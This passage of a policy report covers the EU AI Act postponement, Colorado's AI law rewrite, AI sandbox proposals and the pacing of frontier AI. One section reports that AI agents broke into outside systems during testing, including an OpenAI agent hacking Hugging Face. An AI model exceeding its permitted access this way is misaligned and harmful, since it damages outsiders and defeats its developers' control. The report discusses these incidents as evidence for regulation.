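On November 19, Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", in which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could then keep their stricter requirements, and states could add stronger protections as AI changed.

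Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. But a state law might define incidents more narrowly than the federal law while imposing higher fines. If courts compared each requirement separately, companies might have to follow the strictest part of every law, which is close to the patchwork they wanted Congress to remove.

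A federal floor would therefore make the bargain less attractive to the industry, since companies would accept federal audits and still have to follow stricter state laws. President Trump, whose administration asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could also veto the bill. If Congress and the president cannot agree, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will remain law, and the administration will have to challenge them in court.

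## What happens when an AI law is passed and then postponed?

Colorado and the European Union enacted broad AI laws in 2024, then postponed the main duties before any company had to comply. Unlike a freeze on rules, a postponement leaves companies with definite duties to prepare for, and regulators can use the time to hire staff and write guidance. The duties begin on the new date unless the legislature acts again, so opponents need a new law to stop or delay them.

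Opponents of Colorado's AI law won a change to it in May 2026, about seven weeks before the original duties were due to begin. The EU kept most of its postponed duties but narrowed some.

### Why the EU postponed part of the AI Act

The AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, with duties starting in stages over the next three years. The later stages included the duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control a medical device. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

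The Act states these requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It relies on technical standards for the details of what a company should test and how. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially published, known as a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching requirement.

The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies therefore faced expensive duties without an agreed way to show they had met them.

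On November 19, 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 if it never did. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept only the final dates. With fixed dates, companies know when they must be ready, but the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

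Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but a disagreement about which products the Act should cover delayed it. The final law took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin. If the talks had failed, those duties would have started on schedule.

### Which duties moved?

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus.

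| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market; otherwise unchanged |
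| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

The rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers, were not postponed. Developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group.

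These rules have no harmonised standards either, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It relied instead on a code of practice, which gives companies practical guidance but does not create a presumption that they comply. The EU could perhaps have started the high-risk duties the same way. But only a few companies build frontier models, and they can discuss the details directly with the Commission. The high-risk duties apply to far more companies, many of them small, and some products need approval from outside assessors.

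The omnibus also strengthened the supervision of frontier developers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so a chatbot and the model behind it will usually have the same regulator. The office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and impose fines.

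### A delay that exempts some systems

The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later makes a significant change to the design. A company that sells a single unit before that date can keep selling the same model under the exemption. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from the day it launched.

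The 2024 Act already contained this exemption, but the postponement extended it to stand-alone systems released during the extra 16 months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

AI products change quickly, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the product safer.

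### What else the EU changed

To move the dates, the EU had to amend the Act, and it made other changes at the same time:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They must only take steps to support it.
- Industrial machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028.
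- AI in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people.
- Medium-sized companies can use simpler paperwork and face lower maximum fines.

The main requirements for high-risk systems survived. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), described the omnibus as keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, was disappointed that so little changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU merely bought itself more time. Her criticism makes the Parliament's description easier to believe because she wanted a lighter law.

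Banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). From August 2026, banks still had to tell customers when a chatbot was dealing with them. People who apply for loans or jobs must wait at least 16 more months for the Act's checks on the software that assesses them, although European laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

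### How the EU has used the extra time

By late October 2026, the standards bodies had finished one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission has until August 1, 2027, to explain how the Act fits with existing product safety laws, and until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on how to monitor AI systems after sale. The second deadline leaves companies only three months before the stand-alone duties begin.

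Some preparation can start now. The omnibus allows companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their systems when no other data would work. It also urges the Commission to give the AI Office enough specialists, but leaves funding to the normal budget process.

If the remaining standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement in 2027. The omnibus tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

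### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado modelled its 2024 law on the EU's approach, but with a narrower idea of risk, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The law required developers and the businesses using their systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations. In a letter quoted by the National Law Review, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. They could not agree on how in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only to postpone the start date to June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

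Governor Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and it published a proposal in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted the proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Senators introduced the bill on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

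*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on April 27. The working group had published its proposal about six weeks earlier, so the order did not cause the rewrite. But the order may have made legislators more willing to accept the rewrite, because they could no longer count on the old law taking effect in June.

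The new duties begin on January 1, 2027. The table compares them with those of the 2024 law, which never took effect.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | Removed |
| Assess each system's impact every year and after major changes | Yes | Removed |
| Tell the attorney general about discrimination by a system | Yes | Removed |
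| Give businesses information about a system's uses and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that AI will influence a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

### Refinement or retreat?

Technology companies had warned that the 2024 law would be expensive and would drive businesses away from Colorado, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The law exempted many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the yearly assessments, but a larger employer would have needed one for hiring software it had bought, even though the developer probably understood the software much better. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) defends the new version as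 a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people. The privacy group EPIC is less favourable in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), which stresses that the bill repealed significant parts of the law and delayed it again.

The table supports EPIC's description. Colorado removed the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination and kept mainly those that help a person after a bad decision. A rejected applicant can now learn that software influenced the decision and ask a human to review it. But one applicant cannot see whether the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, which an annual assessment of thousands of applicants might have shown.

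Companies can still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide the blame between the developer and the business using the system, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. This gives both a reason to test for bias, but people can sue only after someone discovers the discrimination.

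### More requests for time in Colorado

Colorado used its first postponement to negotiate a different law and has used part of the second to prepare to enforce that new law. The attorney general must finish the detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the day companies must start following the law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work and assumed it would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

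In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for the rules' duties to begin at least 12 months after the final version appears. The attorney general's department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise is not binding and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. The complaint is reasonable because a company can hardly design a notice before it knows what the notice must contain. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

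As of November 20, the January start date still stood, according to IAPP. Until 2030, the law usually requires the attorney general to give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking them to court, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This sunset clause favours enforcement because the correction period ends unless legislators extend it.

### Did postponement preserve the rules?

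The EU and Colorado postponed their laws for different reasons. The EU was waiting for standards and authorities, which could be put in place without changing the law's duties. Colorado's legislators postponed because they could not agree on what the law should require, so the delay was likely to lead to a new text, especially since the governor had wanted one from the start.

Legislators might have rewritten the Colorado law even without the postponement, but it would have been in force for three months by the time they voted. Some businesses would have begun assessing their systems, which would have given legislators at least a little evidence about what the assessments cost and whether they uncovered discrimination. Instead, legislators removed the duty before anyone had tried it.

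The approaching start date may also have helped consumer groups. If the working group had failed, the 2024 law would still have been due to take effect in June, so companies had a reason to accept some duties in exchange for dropping others. They would have had less reason to bargain if the legislature had repealed the law in 2025.

A duty can still be weakened after it takes effect. The EU weakened the duty to train staff, which had been in force since February 2025, but largely left alone the rules for general-purpose models, which were also in force.

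Two cases cannot show how often postponement leads to weaker rules, especially since one law was modelled on the other. Both postponements concerned AI used in areas such as hiring and lending, where many ordinary businesses face costs. Frontier rules affect fewer but richer companies, which might lobby harder or find compliance easier. The EU's high-risk duties are still a year away, so the Parliament and the Council have time to change them again.

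## Can a sandbox work for frontier AI?

Unlike a postponement, which gives every company more time to comply, a sandbox makes an exception only for the companies that join it, and it lets a regulator watch their products in use. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed an American AI sandbox that would grant broad waivers, while the EU's version mostly offers supervised advice. Both suit a product built on a frontier model, such as a medical app, much better than they suit the model itself.

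### What the SANDBOX Act would let companies skip

Senator Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* on September 10, 2025. The bill would give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, one year to set up a programme of waivers for AI companies. Cruz argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that "outdated or inflexible federal rules" hold back useful products and that the United States must stay ahead of China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the bill.

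Companies could ask to skip a federal agency's guidance and almost any of its rules, even those that Congress ordered it to write. OSTP could not waive a federal statute, a state law or a consumer's right to sue, according to Kraus (2026) in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*.

Under those limits, a company could not get a waiver from the Clean Air Act or from the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act, because both are statutes. Some critics overlook this, including an article in The American Prospect that warns of both waivers. But many statutes have little effect until an agency writes detailed rules, and a waiver from those rules might remove much of the protection that Congress intended.

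### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company sells an app, cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. The company wants to update the app's AI model every week, but an FDA regulation requires a new submission whenever a change could significantly affect a device's safety, so the company asks for a waiver.

The company must have a business in the United States or plan to set one up. In its application, it must name the rule it wants to skip and explain why. It must also list the foreseeable risks to health and consumers' property, and those from deceptive practices, say how it will reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh them. New jobs or a more efficient company would count as benefits, as would gains for patients.

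OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to the FDA, which has 90 days to decide and can ask for one 30-day extension. The FDA must consult industry and technical experts. If it wants to refuse, perhaps because a bad update could recommend a fatal dose, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that is and why a partial waiver would not solve the problem. It can also propose a fix, such as testing each update on old patient records. The company then has 60 days to revise its application, and the FDA has up to 60 days to review it again.

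If the FDA misses its deadline, OSTP presumes the FDA has no objection and may approve the application. OSTP could still reject it, but the medical device specialists work at the FDA. The American Prospect points out that the bill does not limit the number of applications, so companies could submit thousands and overwhelm an agency that has lost staff. By contrast, a drone stayed on the ground while the FAA considered its waiver application.

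A refusal might not be final either. The company could appeal to the director of OSTP, who would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal answered the FDA's concerns. A White House official could therefore overrule the FDA on a question of medical safety. The director could also request waivers on OSTP's own initiative. If an agency refused one of these, Kraus notes, the director could appeal the refusal and then approve that appeal. Any other company could then apply to use the same waiver.

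OSTP has 45 days after approval to give the company a written agreement. If everyone took the maximum time without an extension, and the company appealed the day the FDA refused, the process would take 209 days, or about seven months.

The agreement sets out what the company must do to reduce the risks. The company must also state on a public website that the app is part of a test and may not work as intended. If a consumer is harmed, the company must report it within 72 hours. It also sends OSTP a fuller report near the start of the test, after the halfway point and before the end.

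Now suppose an update recommends too much insulin and puts several patients in hospital. They could sue the company, but the FDA could not fine it for skipping the new submission if it had kept to its agreement. Under the bill, OSTP can revoke a waiver if the company breaks the agreement, but only after giving it 30 days to fix the breach. OSTP cannot revoke a waiver just because the product has turned out to be dangerous. The FDA would keep the powers that Congress gave it directly, such as ordering a recall, but a careful FDA official would also want the agreement to stop the test after a serious injury.

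The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years, according to AGORA's archived full text of the bill, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025). OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. The FDA would have no formal say in renewals, even though it would know the most about whether the updates had harmed anyone.

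Courts might not be able to review a waiver that goes through because an agency missed its deadline. The bill lists the decisions that people can challenge, including an agency's recorded decision and a renewal, but this kind of waiver isn't on the list. A judge would have to decide whether anyone could contest it.

### How a waiver could become a repeal

OSTP would report to Congress every year on the waivers, the number of consumers they affected, and any benefits and harm to the public. Each May, it would send a separate message recommending rules to repeal or amend. Congress could adopt these recommendations by a simple majority in each house, on a timetable designed to prevent committees and individual senators from blocking them. A committee in the first house to consider a resolution would lose control of it after ten legislative days.

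The idea behind this is reasonable. If dozens of companies operate safely without a rule for several years, the rule may be unnecessary, and Congress rarely finds time to remove old rules one at a time. But the director could recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", even if no company had operated without it.

The shortcut also works only for existing rules. Congress could repeal an old rule within weeks if the insulin test showed it was pointless, but if the test showed that weekly updates needed a new kind of safety check, the FDA might have to write a rule in the ordinary way, which can take years. Kraus makes a related point about self-driving cars. Rules written for human drivers fit them badly, but the cars arguably need new standards rather than none, and the bill doesn't encourage agencies to adapt a rule before they drop it.

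The programme would end 12 years after OSTP set it up. Any rules that Congress had repealed by then would stay repealed.

### Where the American proposals stand

The bill has made no visible progress. As archived in June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' page *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025) listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Opponents still took the bill seriously in September, when the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) called it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

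Cruz chairs the committee that would consider the bill, but he will lose that position in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Cruz would also have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

The White House also endorsed sandboxes in its March 2026 legislative plan, according to GovCIO Media's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*. The CLARITY Act, a Senate bill on cryptocurrency, would let financial companies test AI under lighter rules in "AI Innovation Labs". PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) describes a letter from 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups asking the Senate to remove the labs from the bill. The groups said companies could keep developing AI while obeying existing consumer and investor protection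 laws.

### How the EU's sandboxes differ

An EU sandbox would help the insulin company follow the rules, not exempt it from them. The company would agree a test plan with a national authority, which would explain how the AI Act's general requirements apply to the app. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* would protect the company from fines as long as it stuck to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith.

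At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what it learned. The company can show the report to the assessors who check its product, and they must take it into account. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says sandbox lessons should be available to all AI developers, so a competitor could benefit without taking part.

| Question about the insulin app | SANDBOX Act | EU sandbox |
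|---|---|---|
| What does the company gain? | Freedom from the rule on updates | Advice, and protection from fines for honest mistakes |
| Who lets it in? | The FDA, or OSTP if the FDA refuses or misses its deadline | The national authority |
| Who can stop the test? | OSTP, if the company breaks its agreement | The national authority, if nobody can reduce a serious risk |
| Who pays if a patient is hurt? | The company, under existing law | The company, under existing law |
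| What happens at the end? | The rule applies again unless Congress has repealed it | The company gets a report it can use as evidence |

Spain was the only EU country with a working AI sandbox in August 2025, according to a count cited by Marcelin. Five others were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain admitted 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 its AI agency used the experience to publish guidelines for other companies. The guidelines are a useful result after less than a year, but they help companies follow the existing law and don't show whether the law is any good.

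Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by August 2, 2026, but the omnibus that delayed the high-risk duties also moved this deadline to August 2, 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on that day, companies will have four months to test before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Until then, the protection from fines does little for those companies, because they don't yet owe the duties that could lead to a fine.

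The detailed rules have also been slow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) proposed common rules for all the national sandboxes, and the EU's data protection supervisor was still commenting on the draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). Small companies would take part for free, and countries could charge larger ones for the cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025).

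*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three problems: whether authorities have the capacity to run sandboxes, whether they can coordinate, and whether companies will want to join. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have far more resources than others and that companies may pick the least demanding. The problems interact, since a country that struggles to attract companies could be tempted to demand less than the others.

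The EU may also be moving closer to the American idea. On December 4, 2026, national governments agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, including those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The agreement is a recommendation, so it does not change the AI Act's requirements.

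### Utah, Texas and Britain

Utah has the most practical experience with AI sandboxes in the United States. Its AI office can agree to relax state rules for a company that is testing a product. The first agreement was with ElizaChat, a mental-health app for teenagers that risked breaking the state's rules on who may practise therapy. In 2025 the legislature passed protections for people who use mental-health chatbots.

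Sandbox offices rarely contribute to new safety rules. In this case, the test itself may not have helped much, because the office also studied the subject and talked to experts, which it could have done without a sandbox.

In January 2026 Utah went further and let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. This is a sensible way to start, because supervision decreases only as evidence accumulates. But a review of 250 renewals could easily miss a rare problem. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing even one in the first 250 would be about 22 percent.

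Texas created its sandbox in a law that took effect on January 1, 2026. A company can test a system for up to 36 months without punishment under the state rules Texas has waived, and it must report every quarter. Texas cannot waive the law's own bans, such as its ban on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves. A test that began in the first month could run until the end of 2028, so it is too early to expect changes to permanent rules.

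The British government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in October 2025. It would temporarily change particular regulations so that companies could try AI in areas such as health care and planning, and the government could make the successful changes permanent. The lab had no participants at the time, and ministers were still asking whether the government or individual regulators should run it. They did list protections it would never relax, including consumer protection, safety rules and workers' rights. The SANDBOX Act has no such list and relies on agencies, and then on OSTP, to refuse waivers that would be too dangerous.

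### Why frontier models fit badly

A waiver helps a company only if a rule is holding it back. Kraus describes the federal rules that businesses most want relaxed. Lenders have to explain why they refused someone credit, which is difficult if they use a complicated AI model. Banks have to follow guidance from 2011 on managing the risks of their models. Transport rules assume that a person is driving. These rules all restrict how businesses use AI, not how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a frontier model.

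The American rules that apply to frontier developers are mostly state laws, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which OSTP could not waive. A lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen told The American Prospect that companies would claim a federal waiver also protects them from state law. That argument would be weak, because the bill by its terms does not affect any law outside the waiver, but a state could still spend years in court fighting it.

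The EU does have binding rules for frontier models, so protection from fines could be worth more there. But its sandboxes are for testing AI "systems", meaning products such as chatbots, not the models inside them. The omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that small and medium-sized companies would get priority, which makes sense for start-ups but would leave frontier developers waiting behind them.

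Harm from a frontier AI test can also spread beyond the people in it. A model that can find security flaws, for example, could harm people with no connection to the company that built it. In the British money-transfer tests, by contrast, a refund could make up for a customer's loss, and nobody outside the test had much to lose.

This has already happened, with no customers involved. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed in September 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems during testing, including government websites. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limiting the number of users would not have prevented these incidents.

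The SANDBOX Act is poorly written for such cases. A company must report harm to a consumer's health or safety, economic damage and deceptive practices, but the bill defines the risk of economic damage as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. If an agent stole data from another company's server, the agent's developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

A sandbox test also needs an end. If a company publishes a model's weights during the test, people will still have copies after the waiver expires. No supervisor could run a time-limited test of such a model, whatever conditions it wrote into the agreement.

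Another problem is that a frontier model can do many different things. The FDA could judge a model's advice about insulin, but the same model might also write software, advise on investments and help with chemistry. Under the SANDBOX Act, each agency would look only at the rules it enforces, so several agencies could each approve their part correctly while nobody examined whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

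Frontier developers also replace their models often. The lender Upstart had to choose between updating its model freely and keeping its regulatory protection, and a frontier developer might face that choice several times in a two-year test. Regulators might also learn little about a new model from the results for the previous one.

### What a supervised test could still teach

A regulator could learn a lot from a sandbox about products that companies build on frontier models. Suppose 50 firms let an AI agent pay their invoices for six months, under an agreement with a financial regulator. The regulator could see how often the agent paid the wrong person, how often an employee caught the mistake, and whether employees stopped checking once the agent had been right for a few weeks. A laboratory test could not answer the last question, because the answer depends on how people behave when they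 are bored and busy.

The regulator could also learn which near misses are worth reporting. States have already written reporting rules for frontier developers, though they have little experience of what the reports will contain. A few months of detailed records from real use would help them decide what counts as an incident and learn how quickly a company can investigate one.

None of this requires a broad waiver. The regulator needs access to the records, a limit on what the agent can do and the power to stop the test immediately. It should also count harm to outsiders, such as a supplier whose account the agent accidentally exposes. A company that wants early advice or a reputation for safety might accept these terms, but some would not join without a bigger reward.

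Kevin Frazier, who defended the 2025 freeze with Adam Thierer, has proposed such a reward, a legal shield for AI laboratories that join a sandbox. The argument is that companies hide problems they expect to be punished for. AI laboratories, like the space companies that kept their safety data to themselves, might be more open about failures if the government could not fine them for those failures.

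The risk to the public depends on how much the shield covers. Protection from fines for problems that a company reports itself would pose fairly little risk, and the EU already offers something similar. Protection from lawsuits would pose much more, because frontier developers face few specific rules and the fear of having to compensate victims is one of their main legal reasons to be careful. Both the SANDBOX Act and the EU leave that liability in place. A shield against state laws would amount to a freeze on those laws for the companies that joined, which would probably be the ones the laws were written for.

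### Testing models without relaxing rules

Governments can learn about frontier models without offering anyone an exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models, often before release, for developers that agree to give them access. Their specialists try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network or helping with a biological weapon, and then tell the developer what they found.

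In 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The government learned how such an attack works and the public got a safer product, without any regulator giving up power to make rules later.

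This kind of testing also avoids most of the problems that make sandboxes a bad fit. Testers can examine the whole model instead of a single use, can do so before anyone downloads the weights, and don't need a rule to waive. Tests can still go wrong, as the companies' own incidents show, so testers need to run capable agents on an isolated network and monitor them closely.

But testers find only the dangers they look for, and a regulator would still need evidence from real use, which a well-run sandbox could help provide. Testing is also voluntary in Britain and the United States, so neither country's institute can stop a developer from refusing access or releasing a model before the testers have finished.

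The EU has gone further, since the Commission can now demand access to frontier models, but it is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when this power took effect in August 2026. They have to keep up with companies that employ thousands.

In the United States, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month. A week after the accord, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her party will control the committee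 from January, so her plan has a better chance of a hearing than the SANDBOX Act. A law based on it would still need the president's signature.

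## Can lawmakers pause the technology while they write the rules?

A technology pause could make a developer wait until testers have finished with a new model, which neither Britain nor the United States can currently do. American towns used such a pause for mobile phone towers in the 1990s, and in November 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed a narrow version for frontier AI.

### Six months without new phone towers

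In early 1996, the town of Medina, near Seattle, had about 3,000 residents and antennas from two mobile phone companies. Five companies wanted to install more. On February 13, five days after the Telecommunications Act opened the industry to more competition, the town council imposed a six-month moratorium on antenna permits.

The council wanted to know whether companies still needed tall towers and whether they could share sites. Residents worried about their health and the view. The town kept processing applications during the halt, and within two months, with the companies' help, it had learned a good deal about the technology.

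Sprint, which had paid $105.2 million for a regional licence, sued the city of Medina over its temporary halt on antenna permits. The 1996 Act let towns decide where antennas could go, but they could not prohibit mobile service or take an unreasonable time to decide applications. In *Sprint Spectrum, LP v. City of Medina* (1996), a federal judge refused to block the halt, calling it a "short-term suspension of permit-issuing while the City gathers information". Medina had said it would not renew the halt, so Sprint's answer would be delayed by about three months, and the city could still grant permission.

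State law also made it harder to turn a planning pause into a refusal. A town that declared a halt without a public hearing had to hold one within 60 days and adopt findings that justified the halt. A town could stop permits for six months, or for up to a year if it had a plan for the necessary studies. Each six-month renewal required another hearing and new findings. But the law did not limit the number of renewals, so a determined town could perhaps have kept new towers out for years.

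Other courts were less willing to allow delays. In *Sprint Spectrum, L.P. v. Town of West Seneca*, Sprint asked a New York court to make the town consider its applications for three towers. The court ordered the town board to do so at its next meeting despite a moratorium, according to Farrell Fritz's *Zoning and Land Use Planning Law*.

In August 2018, the FCC ruled against these halts nationwide. Best Best & Krieger's *FCC Bans Moratoria on Communications Facilities Deployment* explains that the ruling covers both official moratoria and "de facto" ones, in which a town stops handling permits without declaring a halt. It applies to any halt in accepting, processing or approving applications, so one like Medina's would now be unlawful. The Georgia Municipal Association describes the ruling as a "blanket prohibition", which companies can enforce by petitioning the FCC. A federal appeals court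 upheld it in 2020.

The judge in the Medina case had asked whether the town was making an honest effort to learn. The FCC's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge a town's motives, but it blocked useful pauses as well as abusive ones.

### From a pause to a speed limit

Medina's council had only a few questions to answer, and the companies had a reason to help because they wanted permits. Lawmakers who paused frontier AI would face more questions, some with no known answer. This is partly why recent proposals would slow development at certain points instead of stopping it.

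On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

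Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the hacking of Hugging Face in July had forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a possible law on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, lists the five duties that Amodei would place on companies at or near the frontier:

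- They would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers would examine their models and could block both release and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- They would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
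- They could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Sanders's data-centre bill and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could also stop some development, but Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to every much stronger model, even if nobody had yet found a danger in it.

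British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. They also describe a memo in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

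### How the wait would work

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build still better ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

A 90-day wait would matter more as development sped up. Suppose a company needs a year to build each new model and cannot start until the previous one is available to help. The wait would make each cycle about 25 percent longer. If AI did most of the work and a new model took only 30 days, the wait would make the cycle 120 days, four times as long. The company could use older models in the meantime, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

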